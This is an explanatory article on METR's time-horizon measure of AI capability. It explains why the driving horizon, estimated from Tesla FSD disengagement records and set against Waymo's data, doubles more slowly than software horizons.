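# Why self-driving time horizons double more slowly than software time horizons: METR's 2025 comparison

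## What a time horizon is and what the comparison across domains found

A time horizon measures an AI system's capability in human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025 for software work. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which has a horizon of about four minutes. GPT-4 therefore has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a human four minutes, such as looking up a fact online. The doubling time is the calendar time the horizon takes to double.

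In July 2025 METR extended the time-horizon measure beyond software and compared how fast horizons grow in different kinds of work, including driving. It estimated the driving horizon from records of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a system that a human must watch and be ready to override. The driving horizon grew much more slowly than the horizons for software, mathematics and computer use.

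### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks that a program can score, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a human about three seconds, writing a Python script that converts data files from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take 30 hours.

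To get those lengths, the researchers paid professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks, and timed them. They collected more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts. For 21 tasks without human attempts, the researchers estimated the length themselves. They then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and marked every run as a pass or a fail.

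A time horizon depends a lot on which humans are timed. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project, as the AI does. When Kwa and colleagues compared completion times on some real fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a new hire or freelancer two hours, but might take someone who knows the code a few minutes.

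The last step is to fit a curve to each system's passes and fails, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* and *β* are fitted separately for each AI system. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

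Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of task length lowers the quantity inside σ by 0.6. Its predicted success rate is 65% on a half-hour task, 50% on a one-hour task, 35% on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour task. The predicted rate reaches 80% at about 12 minutes, which is the system's 80% time horizon. This fivefold gap between the two horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

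The 80% horizon also depends on how a system performs on very long tasks. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) explains that a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom separately. When a system gets better at very long tasks, its fitted curve flattens, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon reflects differences between tasks as much as chance variation between attempts at the same task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running page of results, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

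On the same page, METR explains that a thousand one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR wants tasks to be coherent units of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Driving fits this rule awkwardly, because although nobody can drive the second half of a trip before the first, one hour on the highway is much like the next.

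### How fast software horizons double

Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each model's horizon on the model's release date. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon grew over that period from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

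The researchers trust the slope more than any single horizon. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The same reasoning applies to other domains.

An error in the human times that varies with task length changes the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues found a likely example when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects whose human times are annotators' estimates. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, against 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the annotations understate how long the easier problems would take a contractor, which would make the early models' horizons too short and the growth appear too fast. Doubling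 times can therefore differ twofold even within software, perhaps only because of how people assigned the human times.

METR (2026) revised its figures in January 2026 using Time Horizon 1.1, a new suite of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a human eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old suite. The doubling time for 2019–2025 is 196 days on the new suite, although the horizons of the three oldest models in that trend come from the old one. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. The old suite gives 165 days for the same period, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time by about 20%. For models since 2024, the new suite gives 89 days. All of these figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in the regularization of its fits.

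Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that horizons have doubled every four to seven months, a range that roughly covers both the recent and long-term trends.

By May 2026, METR had begun to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the strongest models failed too few of the suite's tasks and humans had been timed on only five of the 31 longest. METR introduced a new suite on November 20 in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

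The update also includes tasks that no program can score, and it is much harder to establish a trend for these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the results useful, though results from the newest models came closer than those from models a year older.

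In a March note on modeling assumptions, METR (2026) thought its software estimates were fairly unlikely to move outside their existing confidence intervals if the model allowed a task's difficulty for AI to depend on more than its human time. Nguyen and Fithian tried a similar approach and found that the difficulty of METR's tasks barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but equal numbers of doublings need not mean equal progress, even within one domain.

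### Kwa's preliminary comparison

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, posted a first comparison across domains some time before METR's full one. Kwa labeled it preliminary and warned of possible data problems. It set METR's software tasks beside five other domains for which some human data existed:

- contest mathematics, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students
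- scientific knowledge, from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics
- video understanding, from Video-MME, which asks questions about clips of up to an hour
- computer use, from OSWorld, where an AI system operates an ordinary desktop
- driving, from Tesla's FSD

Horizons were roughly similar in five of the six domains, including software and driving, but about 100 times shorter for computer use. Since the software horizon was around an hour and a half, the computer-use horizon would be about a minute. Kwa guessed that the gap arose because models were good at taking in a lot of information but bad at acting coherently. A reader offered the more mundane explanation that the models saw the screen poorly and were clumsy with the mouse. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because a horizon reflects how long the failed tasks were,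 not why the models failed them.

The first version of the chart also made every video horizon 60 times too long because Kwa had mixed up units. It gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a video horizon of about 5,000 minutes, or more than 80 hours, on a benchmark whose longest clips last one hour. The corrected figure was about 80 minutes. Kwa credited Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, with helping to find the mistake.

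Even that was probably too generous, because it counted the length of the clip as the human time, and a practiced person can skip through an hour of video and answer in perhaps five or ten minutes. Kwa agreed, having found one question on a long clip that looked doable in about three minutes with a searchable transcript. The models also did about as well on long clips as on short ones, so human time may not predict difficulty there at all.

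A later version of the chart dealt with human failure. On hard contest problems many people who try do not succeed, and their average time then says too little about how hard the problem is. Kwa's correction was

$$\text{adjusted task length} = \frac{\text{average human time}}{\text{human success rate}}$$

If people spend 10 minutes each on a problem and one in four solves it, the adjusted length is 40 minutes. This is the total time it would take, on average, to get one correct answer if every attempt has the same chance of success. This adjustment and question-by-question data from the research group Epoch AI moved the mathematics horizons closer to the others. The new data also showed that models' scores on GPQA Diamond had roughly reached the highest level the benchmark can measure.

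METR's software horizons do not include such a correction, since they use successful attempts only. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that including failed attempts raises the software horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but this possible bias remains untested. Kwa's adjusted domains and METR's software suite therefore measure human time somewhat differently, but in software, at least, the difference affects the length of the horizons far more than their doubling time.

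Driving stood out for how slowly its horizon grew. Kwa reported that the horizon for contest mathematics had risen about 50-fold in the past year, while Tesla's had risen only 6-fold in three years. Software's growth rate was between the two. If a horizon grows by a factor *g* over a period *T*, its doubling time is *T* / log₂ *g*. For mathematics that is 12 months divided by 5.6 doublings, or about 2 months, and for driving it is 36 months divided by 2.6 doublings, or about 14 months.

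| Work and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics, one year (preliminary) | about 2 months | about 50-fold |
| Software since 2023, revised suite | 131 days (4.3 months) | about 7-fold |
| Software 2019–2025, original result | 207 days (about 7 months) | about 3.4-fold |
| Tesla driving, three years (preliminary) | about 14 months | about 1.8-fold |

Rounding in Kwa's figures makes little difference to the driving result. If growth were 5-fold or 8-fold instead of 6-fold, the doubling time would be 15.5 or 12 months, still longer than any METR has measured in software. The choice of software trend matters more. Driving looks about half as fast as the 2019–2025 software trend and less than a third as fast as the trend since 2023. The more recent trend is the fairer comparison because the Tesla record covers three years ending in 2025. A twofold gap is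 also about the size of the discrepancy between SWE-bench Verified and METR's own tasks, so a comparison with the longer trend alone would be rather weak evidence that driving is different.

At the old suite's post-2023 rate of one doubling every 165 days, a software horizon grows about 100-fold in three years. If the horizon of Tesla's driving system grew only 6-fold in that time and the two ended up close together in 2025, then Tesla's system must have started with a horizon roughly 15 times longer than that of the language models of the day.

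## How disengagement records become a driving time horizon

METR estimates a software horizon from a list of tasks of different lengths, each of which an AI system passes or fails. There is no such list for driving. Tesla owners use FSD on trips they would make anyway and take over when they have to. Their records consist of miles and takeovers, so a driving horizon has to be estimated from a failure rate.

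The FSD Community Tracker is a website that collects disengagement records from volunteers. Under its definitions, a disengagement is a takeover in which the driver has to steer, brake or accelerate, for example because the car drifts out of its lane or slows too late. A light tap on the accelerator does not count. A disengagement is critical if it involved a safety problem, such as a likely crash, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Takeovers for a wrong lane, a clumsy merge or courtesy to other drivers are non-critical.

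### From a failure rate to a horizon

The conversion assumes a constant failure rate, meaning that the system is equally likely to fail in every minute, however long it has already driven. If failures come every *m* minutes on average, the chance of a failure in a short interval d*t* is d*t*/*m*. The probability *S*(*t*) of driving for *t* minutes without a failure then shrinks in proportion to itself:

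$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{S}{m}, \quad S(0) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad S(t) = e^{-t/m}$$

Setting *S* equal to a success rate *p* and solving for time gives the horizon at that rate:

$$h_p = m \ln\frac{1}{p}, \qquad h_{50} = m \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,m, \qquad h_{99} \approx 0.01\,m$$

The 50% horizon is shorter than the average time between failures because a few very long runs pull the average up. The 80% horizon is 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 69 times shorter. These ratios are the same for every system, so all three horizons double at the same rate.

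### How well a constant rate fits

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to METR's software tasks and pointed out that under a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon is a half-life. The rate would be constant if a task consisted of many small steps, each with the same chance of failure, and failing any step meant failing the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

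Ord judged by eye that this constant-failure-rate curve fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. It fits the gap between horizons less well. The 80% horizon should be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found a gap of roughly five times across models. Human results depart further from a constant rate. About half of METR's human attempts succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

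Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model of how things fail over time:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

A *k* of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a *k* below 1 means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. A value of about 0.7 would produce the fivefold gap that Kwa and colleagues found. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and stopped assuming a constant failure rate for AI agents. Ord also warned that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", because the Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's curve but gives 99% horizons that are 20 times shorter.

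That concession may have been too large. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mix of tasks with constant but different failure rates can produce the same curves. Agents mostly fail the hard tasks early, and the easy ones keep the success rate up at long durations, which looks like a failure rate that falls with time. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

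Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If every task has a constant failure rate, two runs at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run at a two-hour task. Zhao found that both runs succeeded more often than this for the five strongest models in METR's original data, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. On the newer suite, the result depends on whether METR timed people or estimated the human times. Zhao's test also relies on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that hard tasks are equally common at every length. So nobody has established whether the failure rate on software tasks rises or falls during a task.

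A constant failure rate suits driving better than software. When a problem appears on the road, the driver takes over and the car then carries on, whereas an early mistake in a software task can ruin the whole run and go unnoticed until the end. A 40-mile drive also amounts to two 20-mile drives in a row, but a two-hour programming task is not just two one-hour tasks in a row.

Roads differ, though, so the problem of mixing returns. Roth, who analyzed the tracker's data in June 2026, reports 345 miles per critical disengagement in California and 2,524 in Texas. If one owner in each state drove the same distance, their pooled records would give 607 miles per critical disengagement and a 50% horizon of 421 miles. But if each owner stayed in one state, half of such drives would go about 558 miles without a critical disengagement, a third farther. A pooled rate therefore understates the horizon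 when drivers keep to one kind of road, and is more accurate when long trips cross many kinds.

### The conversion with real figures

Roth's series gives 128 miles per critical disengagement for FSD v10.12.2, 395 for v13.2.9 and 1,950 for all v14 releases together. A car driven by FSD takes about as long over a trip as a car driven by a human, so human time is simply distance divided by speed. With *M* for miles per failure and *v* for average speed, the 50% horizon is

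$$h_{50} = \frac{M \ln 2}{v}$$

For v10.12.2 this is 128 × 0.693, or 89 miles, and at an illustrative 35 miles per hour that takes 2.5 hours.

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | 50% horizon at 35 mph | 99% horizon at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| v10.12.2 | 128 | 2.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| v13.2.9 | 395 | 7.8 hours | 7 minutes |
| v14, all releases | 1,950 | 39 hours | 34 minutes |

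The tracker's drives are far shorter than 39 hours. Under a constant rate, a drive of *d* miles avoids a critical disengagement with probability *e*^(−*d*/*M*), so we can roughly estimate the length of the drives from the share without one. Roth's figures imply 14 to 19 miles for each group of releases from v12.3 to v14.3. For v14, the distance that FSD covers with 99% reliability is about 20 miles, close to what owners actually drive. The 50% horizon of 1,350 miles is an extrapolation to about 75 such drives in a row. By contrast, METR's software data determine the 50% horizon fairly well, but the 99% horizon depends on the choice of curve.

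The choice of 35 miles per hour is arbitrary, but it has no effect on growth. At 25 miles per hour every horizon would be 40% longer, and dividing one horizon by another cancels the speed:

$$\frac{h_2}{h_1} = \frac{M_2 \ln 2 / v}{M_1 \ln 2 / v} = \frac{M_2}{M_1}$$

The doubling time is therefore the same in miles as in hours, as long as average speed doesn't change. If owners had averaged 30 miles per hour with v10.12.2 and 40 with v13.2.9, because they used FSD more on highways, the horizon would have grown 2.3-fold in hours but 3.1-fold in miles.

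### How fast the driving horizon doubles

The doubling time also depends on when each version came out. Tesla extended v10.12.2 to a wide group of testers around June 6, 2022, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta 10.12.2 Rolling Out to 95+ Safety Scores as Promised* (2022). Version 13.2.9 came out on May 11, 2025, according to Not Tesla App's *Update 2025.14.6 (FSD 12.6.4 & 13.2.9)* (2025), and Hetzner's *‘Elon is gambling’* (2025) also puts that release in May.

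These two versions are 35 months apart. The distance grew from 128 to 395 miles, a factor of 3.1 or 1.6 doublings, so each doubling took about 22 months. When Hetzner wrote in July 2025, the tracker listed v13.2.9 at roughly 340 miles, which would give 25 months per doubling.

The driving horizon has grown faster with Tesla's v14 releases. Tesla released v14.2 on November 22, 2025, according to Tessie's *Version 2025.38.9.5* (2025), and v14.3 the following April, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026). The horizon rose from 128 miles in June 2022 to 1,950 in June 2026, which is 3.9 doublings in four years, or about one a year. Nearly all of the speed-up came between v13.2.9 and the v14 figure, when the horizon doubled 2.3 times in about 13 months. That is one doubling every five or six months, not much slower than software since 2023. This recent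 rate is weak evidence of a trend because it rests on only two data points, but METR's July 2025 comparison came before any of the v14 data.

Roth fitted a line to the logarithm of miles per critical disengagement for six versions, giving the newest point a weight of 1, the one before it a half, and so on. The slope implies a doubling every 0.97 years. That is close to the result of the simple calculation, but some of the dates in Roth's code are too early. The code dates v10.12.2 to the start of 2022, v12.6.4 to mid-2023 and v13.2.9 to mid-2024. However, the earlier v12.2.1 did not appear until February 2024, according to Not a Tesla App (2024), and the May 2025 update included both v12.6.4 and v13.2.9.

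Moving those three versions to June 2022 and May 2025, while leaving the rest of Roth's calculation unchanged, shortens the doubling time to 0.88 years. But this result is sensitive to the date of a single version. Roth dates v11.4.4 to mid-2022, only weeks after the wide release of v10.12.2. Moving v11.4.4 a year later as well would shorten the doubling time to 0.71 years, even though that point has only 3% of the total weight. Roth's 90% prediction interval spans about two orders of magnitude by 2032.

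| Basis | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| v10.12.2 to v13.2.9 | 3.1-fold | 22 months |
| v10.12.2 to all v14 releases | 15-fold | 12 months |
| v13.2.9 to all v14 releases | 4.9-fold | 5–6 months |
| Roth's weighted fit | not applicable | 12 months |
| The same fit with three dates corrected | not applicable | 11 months |
| Kwa's preliminary figure | 6-fold in three years | 14 months |

Kwa's sixfold growth is about twice what the first row gives for almost the same length of time. A different starting point could explain the gap. Roth also lists the monthly share of drives without a critical disengagement, which rose from 62% in February 2022 to 75% in March and 86% in June. If drives kept the same average length, the horizon grew 11-fold from February 2022 to February 2025, about 7-fold from March to March, and 2.9-fold from June to June. The corresponding doubling times are 10,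 13 and 24 months. Shifting the three-year window by four months therefore more than doubles the estimated doubling time. All three doubling times are still longer than that of METR's software trend.

### Which disengagements to count

A horizon also depends on what counts as a failure. Roth gives the share of drives with no critical disengagement and the share with no disengagement at all. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, the logarithms of these shares are proportional to the two failure rates. For the v13.2 releases, the shares are 96.5% and 80.2%, so disengagements of any kind were ln 0.802 / ln 0.965 ≈ 6.2 times as frequent as critical ones. Dividing 444 miles per critical disengagement by 6.2 gives one disengagement of any kind about every 72 miles. The same method gives rough figures for other releases.

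| Releases | Miles per critical disengagement | Miles per disengagement of any kind | 50% horizon at 35 mph, critical only | 50% horizon at 35 mph, any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v12.3 | 177 | 26 | 3.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| v13.2 | 444 | 72 | 8.8 hours | 1.4 hours |
| v14.2 | 1,642 | 98 | 33 hours | 1.9 hours |
| v14.3 | 1,750 | 40 | 35 hours | 0.8 hours |

In mid-2025, the software horizon was about an hour and a half. FSD's horizon was about the same if every disengagement counts, and roughly six times as long if only critical ones do. This difference is not surprising in itself, because METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

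The choice between counting critical disengagements and counting all of them has affected measured growth only in recent versions. From v12.3 to v13.2, the horizon grew about 2.5-fold by critical disengagements and 2.8-fold by all of them. From v12.3 to v14.2, it grew 9.3-fold by critical disengagements but only 3.8-fold by all of them, so counting all of them makes the doubling time about 1.7 times as long. With v14.3 as the endpoint, the horizon grew almost tenfold by critical disengagements but only about 1.5-fold by all of them. Roth attributes the low second figure to one build, v14.3.2, which braked for no reason and made navigation errors, and finds that the figure was already recovering in the next build.

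Critical disengagements are probably the closer match to a failed software task, because a car in the wrong lane usually still reaches its destination. Even these may not all be failures, since nobody knows how many would have ended in a crash. Counting only crashes as failures would make the horizon much longer. Roth cites Tesla's figure of one major crash per 5.3 million miles under FSD, or one for about every 2,700 critical disengagements. At 35 miles per hour, this would be a 50% horizon of about 12 years of nonstop driving. But Tesla's figure comes from cars with a human ready to take over, so it measures how well the human and FSD drive together.

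## How reliable the Tesla data is and what Waymo's record adds

Every driving horizon calculated so far depends on the FSD Community Tracker, a site hosted by Elias Martinez, one of the earliest FSD testers. Hetzner reports that volunteers log problems on the car's screen as they happen, which should limit errors of memory. Roth found records from 387 volunteers across all versions. For comparison, owners drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators.

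Tesla has its own disengagement records, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, has refused to share them. In July 2025 the company was also pressing federal regulators to keep its robotaxis' safety record confidential. It does publish crash rates for supervised driving, such as one accident per 7.44 million miles in early 2025.

Tesla has also given a few reliability figures without the data behind them. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a vendor's blog post, reports that Tesla claimed more than 25,000 miles between driver interventions in August 2026. That is about 13 times the tracker's figure for v14. Without a definition of an intervention, readers can't tell whether the two figures conflict.

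### How the biases affect growth

As with software, biases in the tracker's data affect the doubling time only if they changed between versions.

Drivers choose when to use FSD, and one who switches it off before a difficult junction has no disengagement to log, so the tracker's horizons are probably too long. As FSD improves, owners are likely to leave it on in harder places, which would make the horizons seem to grow too slowly. Tesla acknowledges the same selection problem in its own crash comparisons, which do not control for traffic, weather or time of day.

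Drivers also decide which takeovers are critical, since the tracker's definition includes any "unsafe action". As owners come to trust FSD, they may wait longer before stepping in, which would make growth look too fast. But their standards may also rise, so that they now count a lurch they would have ignored in 2022 as unsafe, which would make growth look too slow. It's unclear which effect is larger.

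The mix of volunteers has changed. Tesla first gave v10.12.2 to owners with high safety scores, whereas v14.2 came with a free 30-day trial for about 1.5 million cars. If newcomers take control from the car more readily, the data understates growth. In the first weeks of a release, when most of the data comes from early-access users, the data may instead overstate it. The site also recognizes its top contributors every week, and one of its rankings uses the share of drives with no disengagement. If that ranking compares volunteers, it gives them a small reason to leave out disengagements.

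A shift from city to highway driving makes improvement look faster than it is. Hetzner (2025), *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, reported that v13.2 drove 724 miles per critical intervention on highways and 40 in cities. Roth puts the city share of the tracker's miles at about 62%. If that share fell to 40%, the combined miles per critical intervention, calculated from Hetzner's figures, would rise by 48% with no change in the software.

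The true effect of the shift toward highways is probably smaller, because the 40-mile city figure doesn't fit Roth's 444 miles for v13.2 on all roads. The two would agree only if about 4% of the miles were in cities. The 40-mile figure may include disengagements of every kind. A city figure of about 360 miles would fit Roth's data, and the same shift would then add only 16%.

Some jumps between versions also reflect one-off changes. The highway figure rose from 85 miles for the v12.5 releases to 724 for the newer version, an increase Musk called exponential improvement. But the early v12.5 builds still used hand-written rules on highways, which Tesla replaced with a neural network in September 2024. Hetzner notes that the improvement looks much more linear from that point on. The newer version also ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer.

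These biases could easily change the doubling time by several months, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap with software. The data would have to understate driving's improvement by a factor of 16 for driving to have matched METR's original post-2023 software trend over the three years covered by Kwa's preliminary figure, and some of the biases overstate that improvement.

### What happened with v14

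Small samples are a more serious problem for new releases such as v14, which Tesla began rolling out in October 2025. When volunteers had logged just over 4,000 miles, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported 732 miles per critical disengagement. Electrek had expected 800 to 1,200 miles.

Those figures imply only five or six critical disengagements. If such events are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of five is compatible at the 95% level with a long-run average of anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7:

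$$\frac{4{,}000}{11.7} \approx 340 \text{ miles}, \qquad \frac{4{,}000}{1.6} = 2{,}500 \text{ miles}$$

With six events, the top of the range falls just below 2,000 miles. The data therefore could not show whether v14 was several times better than v13.2.9, which was at 395 miles, or no better.

Other figures for v14 varied even more.

| Tracker figure | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
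| v14, first 4,000 miles or so | 732 |
| v14.1 at its peak in October 2025, city only | 4,109 |
| v14.1 at its peak in Roth's data, city only | 9,300 |
| After the release of v14.2, city only | 809 |
| v14.2.2.5, the v14 build with the most data | 1,051 |
| All v14 releases, June 2026 | 1,950 |

Chance alone can produce a peak like this. If the true average is 1,950 miles between critical disengagements, volunteers who log 4,000 miles have a 39% chance of recording at most one. The tracker would then show 4,000 miles or more, and the next disengagement would cut that figure sharply.

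Roth tested three explanations for the fall after v14.1. This is one person's analysis, and two of the tests are weaker than Roth's conclusions suggest.

The free trial may have brought in inexperienced users who took over more often. To test this, Roth removed everyone with less than 50 miles and found that the share of drives without a critical disengagement changed by at most half a percentage point on any version. Roth concluded that inexperienced users did not explain the overall figures. However, 50 miles is only about three drives, so the filter barely separates experienced users from new ones. Half a percentage point can also be a large change, since only about 1% of v14 drives have a critical disengagement.

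Another possible explanation was that the software actually got worse. Roth compared v13 and v14 using the only 17 volunteers who had usable data on both. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement was 1.6 percentage points higher on v14 on average, and 12 of the 17 improved. A fair coin would come up heads at least 12 times in 17 about 7% of the time, so this is modest evidence that v14 was better than v13. But it doesn't show whether the software got worse between the two v14 releases where the fall occurred. The comparison also leaves out anyone who had no critical disengagements on one or both versions, because the tracker's data format gives no usable rate in that case.

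Roth's preferred explanation was small samples. The highest v14 figures came from builds with very few drives and very wide confidence intervals, and they fell as miles accumulated. This explanation is the best supported of the three, though new users may also have contributed. The only real regression Roth found was in v14.3.2.

Roth concludes that the true v14 figure is about 1,500 to 2,000 miles, which Roth calls a five- to eightfold improvement over v13. Compared with Roth's own v13 figures of 395 to 444 miles, the improvement is closer to three- to fivefold. Using v14.2.2.5 as the endpoint instead of all v14 releases raises the doubling time since June 2022 from 12 months to at most 16.

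The figures for older versions are less volatile. The figure for v13.2.9 changed by only about 16% in a year, so METR's comparison, which predates v14, avoided the largest changes.

The rate of critical disengagements gets harder to measure as FSD improves. Estimating it to within roughly 20% takes about 100 critical disengagements. Volunteers need to drive 12,800 miles to record that many if one occurs every 128 miles, but 195,000 miles if one occurs every 1,950. Roth notes that 76% of the volunteer records for v14 contain no critical disengagement. We would expect that share at 1,950 miles per event if each volunteer had driven about 535 miles.

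The problem will be worse for v15, which reached its first customers on November 21, 2026. Tesla claims that a new vision system cuts the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but has given no baseline (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*). *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) cites Electrek's estimate of roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions. That implies a baseline of about 2,000 miles, close to the tracker's figure for v14. If the baseline were instead the 25,000 miles that Tesla reportedly claimed in August, v15 would average more than 600,000 miles between critical interventions.

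If 50,000 miles is right, the driving horizon has doubled about every six months since June 2022, slightly faster than METR's software trend for 2019–2025 but slower than the recent software trend. Volunteers can't confirm that mileage figure quickly. If critical disengagements happen once every 50,000 miles on average, they would have a 92% chance of seeing none in their first 4,000 miles, and seeing none would show only that the true average is probably above 1,300 miles.

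### Whether Tesla is the right company to measure

A reader of Kwa's preliminary comparison objected that a chart of AI progress should follow the best system and that Tesla's was not, and asked for figures from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Kwa would have liked to use them, but replied that Waymo's data seemed to go back only to September 2024 and covered crashes and injuries, not disengagements. Kwa had seen claims of one disengagement every 17,000 miles but did not believe them without a precise definition.

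Some older data exists because California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements. Waymo's rate in its California testing was 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2016 and 0.18 in 2017, according to its *The world’s longest and toughest ongoing driving test*. Waymo reported a rate of 0.09 for 2018. Hetzner gives a 2023 figure, probably the one Kwa had seen.

| Year | Miles per disengagement | Doubling time since previous row |
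|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 5,000 | not applicable |
| 2017 | 5,595 | about 6 years |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 12 months |
| 2023 | 17,311 | nearly 8 years |

From 2016 to 2018, Waymo's distance between disengagements grew 2.2-fold, or one doubling every 21 months. That is about the same as Tesla's 22 months from v10.12.2 to v13.2.9, and far slower than the doubling for software. The 2017 and 2018 figures are based on roughly 63 and 110 disengagements, so chance affects them less than it did the early v14 data. Still, almost all of the growth came in a single year.

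The 2023 figure would make Waymo's progress look slower still, but Waymo kept changing the conditions its cars were tested in. Waymo says it seeks out difficult places and expects more disengagements when it enters new territory or adds new skills. By October 2023, its cars had also driven 7 million miles with no human driver. These trips had no test driver to take over, so the routes that Waymo's cars handled best were probably dropping out of the disengagement record.

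Waymo's test drivers also behave differently from Tesla owners. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the consultant Brad Templeton explains that companies train test drivers to take over whenever they feel at all uncomfortable. Waymo then replays the event in simulation to see what the car would have done. Many takeovers turn out to be unnecessary, and others prevented only a harmless mistake, such as drifting briefly into an empty lane. The software also hands back control when an internal check fails, often when there is no danger. Templeton therefore thought Waymo's cars went much farther than 11,000 miles between necessary takeovers.

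A Tesla owner can't replay a drive and records only what seemed critical at the time. Waymo's 11,017 miles per takeover in 2018 and Tesla's 1,950 miles per critical takeover in 2026 therefore measure different things. The difference in definitions probably makes Waymo's lead look smaller than it is, since Waymo's figure includes many harmless takeovers. Differences in roads could make the lead look smaller or larger.

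### Why crash rates do not give a comparable trend

Waymo's more recent evidence comes from cars with nobody at the wheel. These cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, and Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
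| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Independent work supports the general result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

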